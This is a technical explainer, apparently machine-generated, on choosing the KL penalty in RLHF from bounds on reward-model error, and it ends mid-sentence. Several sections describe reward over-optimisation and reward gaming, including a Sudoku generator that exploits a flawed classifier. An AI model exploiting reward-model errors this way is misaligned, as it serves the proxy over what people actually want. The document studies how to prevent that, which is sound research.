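# Using reward-model error bounds to set the penalty in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of generative models

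## Learned rewards, the KL penalty and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, so that it produces outputs people prefer. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) splits the procedure into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model to predict them, then use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards outputs the reward model scores highly.

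Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is learned, it makes mistakes, and the search will also find outputs whose scores are too high. Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its state before reinforcement learning. They mostly choose the strength of the penalty, the coefficient beta, by trial and error, but could in principle set it using a bound on the reward model's error.

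The generator is the model that reinforcement learning changes, and the reference model is the frozen model it starts from. Both are treated here as probability distributions over outputs, which may be text or, for diffusion models, images. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. The true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure, and it is never observed during training.

### From human choices to a score

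Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers an input with four candidate outputs and asked them to pick the best one. In early experiments they had asked for absolute scores, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better.

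A choice between two outputs is not yet a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It gives every output y a score r(y) and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An output that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. To train the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model, added a layer that produces one number, and adjusted the parameters to minimise the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over the human judgements.

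The formula uses only differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs. The formula also treats human choices as noisy, and the noise can be large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the formula, using a strong reward model's scores as r. Of these labels, 33.6% favoured the output with the lower score.

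Sometimes the training data already contains numerical scores, such as ratings on a fixed scale or laboratory measurements. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) lists direct ratings and pairwise comparisons among the usual kinds of training data. Developers can fit a reward model to such numerical scores by ordinary regression, minimising the squared difference between prediction and measurement, and the model's outputs keep the units of the measurement.

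Either way the result is imperfect, and some of the errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries, which a generator can easily produce.

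### The penalised objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement-learning step the generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score better than expected. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the model. If the score were all that counted, the best generator would return the single top-scoring output every time. So developers subtract a penalty. Write p(y) for the generator's probability of an output and q(y) for the reference model's, leaving the prompt implicit:

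maximise: average of r(y) over the generator's outputs − beta × KL(p‖q)

The density ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is how many times more likely an output y is under the generator p than under the reference model q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log w over the generator's own outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the generator puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. For text, log w is a sum over tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), and implementations usually apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

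This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives in a few lines. Define

p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/beta) over the reference model's outputs and makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting p\* into the objective turns it into beta × log Z − beta × KL(p‖p\*). The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum: the reference distribution, with every output reweighted by exp(reward/beta). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the exponentiated reward plays the part of evidence. Actual training only approaches p\*. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a test with a known reward, and after two million training samples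 their generator still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Take three possible outputs, low, middle and high, each with reference probability 1/3 and with proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2. At beta = 1 the weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. At beta = 0.2 they are 1, exp(5) = 148 and exp(10) = 22,026. Dividing by the totals gives the optimal generators:

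| | low | middle | high | mean proxy reward | KL | chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum, beta = 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 0.532 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.993 | 1.058 | 1.960 |

At beta = 1, the optimum scores 1.575 − 0.266 = 1.309. Always returning the high output would score 2 − log 3 = 0.901, less than the 1.000 from leaving the reference model unchanged. At beta = 0.2, the penalty has almost no effect.

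Reward and beta enter the solution only through their ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. The effect of a beta of 0.1 therefore depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The last column of the table holds a different measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference model's outputs. At beta = 1 the three density ratios are 0.270, 0.734 and 1.996, the squared differences from 1 are 0.533, 0.071 and 0.991, and their mean is 0.532. Adding 1 gives the coverage coefficient C = 1.532, which is also the plain average of w over the generator's outputs. (Some papers put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence, which halves the numbers.)

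When the reference model has three equally likely outputs, KL and chi-squared divergence behave similarly, since KL cannot exceed log 3 = 1.10 and chi-squared cannot exceed 2. They differ much more when outputs are rare. If a generator always returns an output to which the reference model gave probability one in a thousand, its KL divergence is 6.9 and its chi-squared divergence is 999. If that probability is one in a million, KL only doubles, to 13.8, while chi-squared rises to 999,999. The right one to penalise depends on how fast reward-model error grows with distance from the reference model.

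### Over-optimisation

Suppose that the reward model has overrated the high output, and that its true reward is 0.5 instead of 2. The mean true reward is 0.500 for the reference model, 0.577 at beta = 1 and 0.503 at beta = 0.2, while the mean proxy reward rises from 1.000 to 1.575 to 1.993. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, separates it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task. An over-optimised generator earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks what people wanted.

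Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation using human judges. They trained several summarisers against the same early reward model, with different values of beta, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

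Plotting such curves in detail takes more human labels than most budgets allow. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work. They treated its score as the true reward, which makes it a "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised generators against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

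They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with beta set to zero. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: draw n outputs from the reference model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL distance is known exactly, log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score shifted so that the reference model sits at zero, these curves fitted the gold score R:

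best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them alpha and beta, but their beta is not the penalty coefficient.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, beyond which the fit predicts a generator worse than the one before training. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and so a later, higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula is more a convenient fit, since its slope at the origin is infinite.

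Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because if the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, selecting on it would still raise the gold score, only more slowly than the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty, using a generator and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each and several values of beta. The gold score depended only on the KL distance reached. A larger beta made a run settle at a shorter distance, where the gold score was about the same as an unpenalised run's at that distance, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL distance, the penalty did raise the proxy reward, as the closed-form solution implies, since p\* has the highest proxy reward of any generator at its distance. But there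 was no measurable gain in gold reward. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, but cites no measurement for this, and these results are evidence against it. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also restrains each update even when beta is zero, so their unpenalised runs were still partly restrained.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula's error is roughly half that of a quadratic fit. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues again used the gold-model design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, to study how far the generator should move for a given amount of preference data.

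A reward model that does well on held-out data can still fail badly when a generator is trained against it. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples, of which 500 were invalid grids labelled as valid, all ending in the digit 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data. A generator trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7 and earned a reward above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. Training a generator only to imitate the same flawed positive examples had produced 74.7% valid grids. A KL penalty was in place throughout, but Pang and colleagues had tuned beta for the highest learned reward in order to show the failure. Anyone who tunes beta by the learned reward risks causing the same failure unintentionally.

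### Two jobs for one coefficient

According to Lambert, the KL penalty remains the most common restraint in RLHF as of 2026. It is hard to set partly because it serves two purposes.

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep outputs coherent and varied. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep it grammatical and on topic. They also ran a version in which the reward was a known, fixed sentiment classifier, so there was no reward-model error. Even there, they write, optimising without the penalty would have produced incoherent text, because the reward did not measure coherence.

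The KL penalty's other purpose is to limit the harm from reward-model error by keeping the generator among outputs that the reward model can judge. Only this purpose would disappear if the reward model were perfect. A bound on reward-model error can therefore help set the penalty only for this purpose, and a beta derived from such a bound may be too small to keep the text readable.

The KL penalty also seems to be less necessary in some settings. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, found that the penalty mostly hindered training, because the generator was meant to move far from its starting point. Programs can often check answers in those domains, which probably leaves less reward error to guard against.

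When the reward is learned, researchers have set the penalty coefficient beta in a fairly ad hoc way. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, so for other tasks they chose a target distance (6 nats for descriptive writing, 10 for positive sentiment) and used a controller that adjusted beta by up to 2% at a time to keep the KL distance near the target. This makes runs comparable, but researchers still have to choose the target. Pang and colleagues describe beta as hard to tune.

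The three-output example shows why no single default value of beta suits every case. If the high output is overrated by 1 or less, it is still at least as good as the middle one, and a smaller beta is better. If it is overrated by 1.5, the best beta is almost exactly 1. If it is overrated by 2, any move towards it does damage, so the best beta is infinite, which leaves the reference model unchanged. A developer who sees only the proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2 cannot tell these cases apart, so choosing beta requires some information about the reward model's error.

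## How reward-model error grows as the generator moves away from its data

Developers can usually check a reward model only on outputs like those in its training data, which typically come from the reference model. After fine-tuning, the generator produces a different mix of outputs, and the reward model may be much less accurate on them. Setting the penalty from the reward model's error therefore requires bounding the error on the generator's outputs using the error on the reference model's outputs. Several inequalities do this, but they make different assumptions about the error and lead to different divergences.

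The error e(y) is the learned reward of an output y minus its true reward, so it is positive when the reward model overrates the output. E_q[·] and E_p[·] are averages over the outputs of the reference model and the generator, respectively. E_p[e] is therefore how much the generator's mean learned reward exceeds its mean true reward. In the three-output example, where the reward model overrates the high output by 1.5, E_q[e] is 0.5. At beta = 1, E_p[e] is 1.575 − 0.577 = 0.998.

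### Average, worst-case and pointwise error

The usual measure in the theory is the average error epsilon = √E_q[e²], the root-mean-square reward-model error on the reference model's outputs. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) define it separately for each prompt and warn that it may not be the tightest measure, so bounds built on it may be conservative. The worst-case error is the largest |e(y)| over all possible outputs. A pointwise error bar is a function u(y) that exceeds |e(y)| with high probability, which can be small for familiar outputs and large for unfamiliar ones.

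If the reward model's error were at most M on every output, distance from the reference model would hardly matter, because E_p[e] could not exceed M for any generator. Training data rarely justify such a bound, as a four-output example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows. With the sample size set to n = 100, the reference model returns output A half the time, B and C with probability 1/200 each, and D otherwise. Two candidate reward functions both assign 0.5 to A and 0 to D, but one assigns 1 to B and 0 to C, and the other does the opposite. A sample of 100 comparisons contains neither B nor C about 13% of the time, and then both functions fit the data equally well. Choosing the wrong one produces a root-mean-square error of only 0.1 under the reference model, but a worst-case error of 1.

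Numerical scores are the best source for the average error, because regression minimises it directly and held-out measurements can estimate it. The developer has to subtract the variance of the measurement noise from the mean squared error. If held-out predictions have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 and independent measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, then epsilon is √(0.25 − 0.16) = 0.3.

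Pairwise preferences are less informative. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that developers typically cannot measure the reward model's squared error from these labels, because no label contains the true reward.

Neither kind of data gives error bars for individual outputs without an assumption about how the reward of one output constrains the reward of another, such as that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the reference model's distribution is continuous, changing the reward arbitrarily on a set of probability zero does not change any average, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes.

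### Why preference data fix only differences

Suppose a reward model adds 7 to the score of every output for one prompt and subtracts 3 from the score of every output for another. Preference data can't reveal these constants, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences. An epsilon computed from raw scores could therefore be very large even for a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly.

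The constants do no harm in training either. In the optimal generator, q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)/Z, a constant added to r multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. So the useful quantity to bound is the error in the gain over the reference model:

proxy gain − true gain = E_p[e] − E_q[e]

A per-prompt constant cancels here. In what follows this difference is the inflation of the gain.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues measure error on pairs of outputs drawn from the reference model. They subtract the true score gap from the learned score gap and average the square of the result. If the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class of reward models contains the true reward up to a constant, this average shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) converts it to an error on single outputs by using the fact that, once the mean error is removed, the average squared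 error on pairs is twice that on single outputs. A root-mean-square error of 0.42 on score gaps thus corresponds to a root-mean-square error, epsilon, of 0.30 on single outputs.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee with a factor that is exponential in the range of the true reward. They regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. It arises because large score gaps produce nearly identical win rates. The better output wins 99.3% of comparisons when the gap is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10, a difference that a few hundred labels can barely detect.

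Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) write in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gap between learned and true reward can grow without limit even when the Bradley-Terry loss is perfectly minimised. Part of that gap may be a constant added to every score for a given prompt, which is harmless. But misjudging the size of a large difference in score between two outputs is harmful, because the generator's probabilities depend on exp(r/beta).

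### From average error to the chi-squared divergence

To carry the average error over to the generator, first rewrite the generator's average as a weighted average over the reference model's outputs. Since p(y) = q(y) × w(y),

E_p[e] = E_q[w × e]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square values:

|E_q[w × e]| ≤ √E_q[w²] × √E_q[e²]

The second factor is epsilon. For the first, weighting by q × w is the same as weighting by p, so E_q[w²] = E_p[w], which is the coverage coefficient C. The result is

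|E_p[e]| ≤ epsilon × √C

Replacing w with w − 1 in the same steps shows that the gain is inflated by at most epsilon × √(C − 1). This bound is zero when the generator has not moved.

The three-output example comes close to this limit. Errors of 0, 0 and 1.5 give epsilon = 0.866. At beta = 1, C is 1.532, so the bound is 1.072, and the actual E_p[e] is 0.998. At beta = 0.2, the bound and the actual value are both 1.490, because the generator puts nearly all its probability on the one output where the reward model is wrong.

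Tang and colleagues prove this inequality for a learned reward in RLHF, where their coverage coefficient is the square root of C. They assume that every output the generator can produce has nonzero probability under the reward model's training distribution, that C is finite, and that the average squared error is bounded. They make no assumptions about how the error is distributed across outputs.

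The analysis also allows the prompts to change. The overall coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in outputs at the prompt where that shift is largest. For instance, if all the prompts in deployment come from one half of the labelled distribution, the prompt factor is √2, so the error bound is about 41% larger even before fine-tuning changes the generator.

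In general, no argument can improve on √C. Huang, Block and colleagues consider any method that selects outputs using only a reference model and an imperfect reward model. For every coverage level C from 16 up to the highest the reference model allows, they construct a true reward, a reward model with average error epsilon, and a competing generator with coverage at most C. The method falls short of that competitor by at least a quarter of epsilon × √C.

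The bound can still be loose for a particular reward model. The inflation equals the covariance between e and w over the reference model's outputs, which is their correlation times the standard deviation of e times √(C − 1). The Cauchy-Schwarz bound assumes that this correlation is 1, as if the generator favoured outputs exactly in proportion to how much the reward model overrates them.

For long outputs, the bound can exceed the whole range of the reward, which makes it useless. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each token of a text independently, with a coverage coefficient of only 1.1 per token. The coefficients multiply, so after 200 tokens C is about 190 million. With epsilon = 0.3, the bound is then about 4,100, even though the reward is between 0 and 1.

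### From sub-Gaussian error to the KL divergence

KL divergence adds across tokens instead of multiplying, so in the same example it is at most 200 × log 1.1 = 19.1 nats. A bound based on KL would therefore grow much more slowly, but it requires an assumption about the tails of the error.

The derivation starts from the solution of the penalised objective. For any reward r, no generator can score more than beta × log E_q[exp(r/beta)]. Setting beta = 1 and replacing r by t × e, for a positive number t, gives

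t × E_p[e] − KL(p‖q) ≤ log E_q[exp(t × e)]

This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Now suppose the error has mean zero on the reference model's outputs and is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma. That means log E_q[exp(t × e)] ≤ t² × sigma²/2 for every t, or roughly that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. Dividing by t gives

E_p[e] ≤ KL(p‖q)/t + t × sigma²/2

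The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/sigma, where the two terms are equal and their sum is

E_p[e] ≤ sigma × √(2 KL(p‖q))

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states this inequality for the reward itself and uses it to explain why the proxy reward in experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues grows roughly with the square root of KL. The same mathematics applies to the error. Mroueh also gives a version for sub-gamma variables, which can have somewhat heavier tails. This version adds a term proportional to KL, so the bound eventually grows linearly with KL. If the tails are heavier still, E_q[exp(t × e)] may be infinite for every positive t, in which case no bound of this form exists.

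Bounded errors are always sub-Gaussian, with a scale no larger than the worst-case error M. The resulting bound, M × √(2 KL), is of limited use because it exceeds M once KL passes 0.5. Mroueh also calls boundedness unrealistic for most reward models, whose final linear layer can produce any number.

The tail assumption is hard to check on data. A generator that keeps only a fraction exp(−10) of the reference model's outputs for a prompt has a KL divergence of 10 nats. A developer would need, on average, 22,000 samples from the reference model to see one such output, and would need a reliable measurement of each sample's true reward.

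### The best of 16 samples

Best-of-n sampling makes both distances easy to compute. Suppose the score is continuous, so that ties never occur, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For a reference output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n samples has density n × u^(n−1), which is also its density ratio w. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, as before, and averaging w² over the reference model's outputs gives

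C = n²/(2n − 1)

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats and C is 256/31 ≈ 8.26. With an error of 0.3, the KL bound is 0.3 × √3.67 ≈ 0.57 and the chi-squared bound is 0.3 × √8.26 ≈ 0.86. The table repeats the calculation for other values of n, with both epsilon and sigma set to 0.3.

| n | KL (nats) | C | KL bound | chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.29 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
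| 16 | 1.84 | 8.26 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 1.03 | 6.71 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 30,000 | 1.34 | 52.0 |

These distance formulas are exact only for a continuous score. Mroueh proves that they are still upper bounds under weaker conditions, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate of the KL divergence for discrete outputs.

The KL bound is always smaller when sigma equals epsilon, since KL is at most log C. But epsilon is an average, so a rare large error barely affects it, while sigma has to cover the tails of the error distribution. Sigma is therefore never smaller than the standard deviation of the error and can be much larger.

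An error of e = 0.104 × w is concentrated on the highest-scoring outputs. It stays below 0.06 for the lower 80% of the reference model's outputs and reaches 1.67 at the top. Its root-mean-square value is 0.3, but the best of 16 samples has an average error of 0.86, exactly the chi-squared bound. A developer who used 0.3 as sigma would have expected an average error of at most 0.57. Even after subtracting the mean error of 0.10, the true sigma is at least 0.40.

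In the more extreme four-output example, the error is 1 on one rare output, −1 on another and 0 elsewhere, with epsilon = 0.1. A generator that always returns the overrated output has C = 200 and KL = 5.30 nats. Its actual error is 1, and the chi-squared bound is 1.41. Using 0.1 as sigma would give a KL bound of 0.33, which is invalid because it is below the actual error. The correct sigma, 0.307, gives a KL bound of 1.00.

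When the tail assumption holds, the KL bound estimates the error much more closely. If the true reward is constant and the score's error is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3, the highest-scoring of 16 samples has a score that exceeds its true reward by 0.53 on average, close to the bound of 0.57.

Which case is more realistic depends on the reward model. In Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the generator exploited errors even though they were rare. Huang, Block and colleagues show that the rapid growth in the last column of the table can occur. For each n, they construct a problem in which best-of-n sampling falls short of a well-covered competitor by an amount proportional to √n × epsilon, up to logarithmic factors. A developer who knows only epsilon cannot rule out such a problem.

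### Errors that vary smoothly

All of these bounds use the density ratio, so none applies to a generator that produces outputs the reference model never produces. If the reference model always returned the number 0 and the generator always returned 0.1, both KL and C would be infinite, although the outputs are nearly the same.

The Wasserstein distance handles this case. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as the smallest average distance between paired points, over all ways of pairing samples from one distribution with samples from the other. In the example it is 0.1. Now suppose the error is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between outputs. For any pairing of generator outputs y with reference outputs y′,

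E_p[e] − E_q[e] = average of (e(y) − e(y′)) ≤ L × average distance between y and y′

With the best pairing, the right-hand side becomes L × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a theorem that *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) applies to language-model alignment, implies that functions with constant L can come arbitrarily close to this limit. The developer therefore cannot tighten the bound without knowing more about the error.

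In the Wasserstein bound, the average error on reference outputs, epsilon, is added to the distance term, whereas in the chi-squared bound it multiplies the distance. More training data may reduce epsilon without reducing L. If the learned reward becomes accurate on average but still fluctuates around the true reward, the Wasserstein bound hardly improves.

The Lipschitz assumption applies to both the true reward and the learned one. Engineers can limit how steeply a reward model varies, but not how steeply the quality it is meant to measure varies. Changing one digit makes a valid Sudoku grid invalid, so the true reward jumps between neighbouring grids when distance is the number of changed digits. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies learned simulators of an environment, calls the assumption indispensable for its own Wasserstein bound, because a small distance does not limit how much an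 arbitrary discontinuous function can change. The choice of distance therefore matters a great deal for text. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty on each token's distribution with a Wasserstein penalty.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rests on a related idea. A kernel k(y, y′) is a function that scores how similar two outputs are, and it defines a space of smooth functions, each with a norm that is larger for rougher functions. If the error belongs to this space and its norm is at most B, then

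|E_p[e] − E_q[e]| ≤ B × MMD(p, q)

The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz, this time in the function space. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two generator outputs, plus the average similarity between two reference outputs, minus twice the average similarity between one of each. It can be estimated from samples without computing their probabilities, which makes it practical for some image generators. But with a Gaussian kernel, the space contains only very smooth functions, so an error with a sudden jump lies outside it. B is then infinite, and the bound gives no information. Even when the error is in the space, its norm depends on the unknown true reward.

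### From the proxy gain to the true gain

Subtracting a bound on the inflation from the proxy gain gives a guaranteed minimum for the true gain. Suppose the proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so that the best of 16 samples gains 1.77 over the reference model. If we know only that epsilon = 0.3, the inflation is at most 0.3 × √7.26 = 0.81, and the true gain is at least 0.96. If the error is also sub-Gaussian with scale 0.3, the true gain is at least 1.19.

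Mroueh asks the opposite question, how large the true gain can be, and gives two answers. The first concerns a generator that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective for the proxy reward. Let t be the generator that would solve it for the true reward with the same beta. Then the proxy-trained generator is t with every output reweighted by exp(e/beta). Because the KL divergence between the two cannot be negative,

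true gain ≤ proxy gain − beta × log E_t[exp((e − E_q[e])/beta)]

The subtracted term is close to the mean error on t's outputs when beta is large and close to the maximum error when beta is small. In the three-output example with beta = 1, the term is 0.227, so the true gain is at most 0.575 − 0.227 = 0.348. The true gain in this example is 0.077.

Mroueh then assumes that the subtracted term is at least delta × KL(t‖q) for some positive delta, so the proxy overrates outputs more as the ideal generator moves further from the reference model. If the proxy reward is also sub-Gaussian with scale sigma, the true gain is at most sigma × √(2 KL(p‖q)) − delta × KL(t‖q). If the two KL terms were equal, this bound would have the same shape as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, rising with the square root of KL and then falling. The fall follows from the assumption about delta, which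 Mroueh does not measure. The result therefore shows that growing overestimation is enough to produce over-optimisation, but it does not predict where the peak will be.

The second answer applies to best-of-n sampling and requires a limit M on the worst-case error. Measuring the gain with the true reward instead of the proxy then changes it by at most 2M × TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For n = 16, TV is 0.78, so with M = 0.3 the gain changes by at most 0.47. This bound is smaller than both earlier ones, and because TV is at most 1, it cannot exceed 0.6 for any n.

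Monteiro Paes and colleagues criticise the square-root bound on the proxy gain because it relies on sub-Gaussian tails and requires access to the trained generator. They prove that the proxy gain for the optimal generator is exactly beta × (KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)). In the three-output example with beta = 1, this is 0.266 + 0.309 = 0.575, which matches the gain found earlier, while Mroueh's bound gives 0.596. They also rewrite the gain as a covariance over the reference model's outputs, so developers can estimate it before training. In their experiments, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though a small beta required more.

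The same paper bounds how much true reward is lost by training on the proxy instead of the true reward. For bounded rewards, the loss is at most epsilon times the standard deviation of the true reward times a constant that depends on beta. In the three-output example, training on the true reward would give a mean true reward of 0.660 at beta = 1 and 0.956 at beta = 0.2, while training on the proxy gives 0.577 and 0.503. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.2 therefore increases the loss from 0.083 to 0.453, although the reward model's error is the same in both cases.

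The guaranteed minimum true gain is more useful for setting the penalty than a maximum. In the three-output example, epsilon is 0.707 after removing the mean error, and the inflation at beta = 1 is at most 0.707 × √0.532 = 0.516. The true gain is therefore at least 0.059, compared with the actual 0.077. At beta = 0.2 the minimum falls to 0.003, even though the proxy gain rises to 0.993. A developer can train the generator to maximise this minimum directly, which makes epsilon the weight on the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

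## Setting the penalty from the amount of preference data

Maximising the guaranteed minimum directly means penalising a square root, which is awkward in training because the square root of a divergence is not an average over outputs. The coverage coefficient C is the mean density ratio w over the generator's outputs, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm can give each output y the score r(y) − beta × w(y). The mean of these scores is the proxy reward minus beta × C. Huang, Zhan and colleagues build their method on this objective. The best value of beta depends on both epsilon and how far the good generators lie from the reference model.

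### From epsilon to a coefficient

Take any generator as a target and call its coverage coefficient C\*. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the trained generator. Training maximises the penalised proxy reward, so the trained generator does at least as well on it as the target does:

proxy(trained) − beta × C ≥ proxy(target) − beta × C\*

By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the reward model overrates the trained generator by at most epsilon × √C and underrates the target by at most epsilon × √C\*. Inserting both limits gives

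true(target) − true(trained) ≤ epsilon × √C\* + beta × C\* + (epsilon × √C − beta × C)

The bracket depends on where training ends up, but it has a ceiling. Written with x = √C, it is epsilon × x − beta × x², which is largest at x = epsilon/(2 × beta), where it equals epsilon²/(4 × beta). So

shortfall ≤ epsilon × √C\* + beta × C\* + epsilon²/(4 × beta)

The first term is there because the reward model may underrate the target. The second is what the penalty charges the target for its distance from the reference model, and it grows with beta. The third is the over-optimisation that the penalty still allows, and it shrinks as beta grows. The sum is smallest when the last two terms are equal, which happens at

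beta = epsilon / (2 × √C\*)

and the bound is then 2 × epsilon × √C\*.

Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and C\* is 9. A target that returns only the best ninth of the reference model's outputs, for example, has this coverage. The formula gives beta = 0.1/6, or about 0.017, and a bound of 0.6. The table also shows a beta ten times too small and one ten times too large.

| beta | underrated target | penalty on target | over-optimisation | bound |
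|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0017 | 0.300 | 0.015 | 1.500 | 1.815 |
| 0.017 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.600 |
| 0.17 | 0.300 | 1.500 | 0.015 | 1.815 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1.8 is uninformative. Smaller mistakes in beta have less effect. Setting it to half or twice the right value raises the bound only from 0.6 to 0.675.

Preference data determine only the differences between scores, so it is better to subtract the mean error for each prompt and repeat the steps with √(C − 1). Beta becomes epsilon/(2 × √(C\* − 1)), or 0.018 in the example, and the bound falls to 0.57. This version also limits how much worse the trained generator can be than the reference model. When the reference model itself is the target, the first two terms are zero, so the difference is at most epsilon²/(4 × beta), which is 0.14 here.

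A developer will rarely know C\*. The cautious choice is beta = epsilon/2, the value the formula gives for C\* = 1. If epsilon = 0.1 and the true C\* is 9, the bound is then 0.8, compared with 0.6 when beta is set using the true C\*. The gap is larger for more distant targets. At C\* = 100, the bound is 6.05 instead of 2.

### More comparisons, smaller beta

Huang, Zhan and colleagues replace epsilon by a quantity that depends on the number of comparisons n. Let R be the range of the true reward, N the number of generators that training could return, and V a limit on the reward differences that any of those generators implies (a notion explained below). Define

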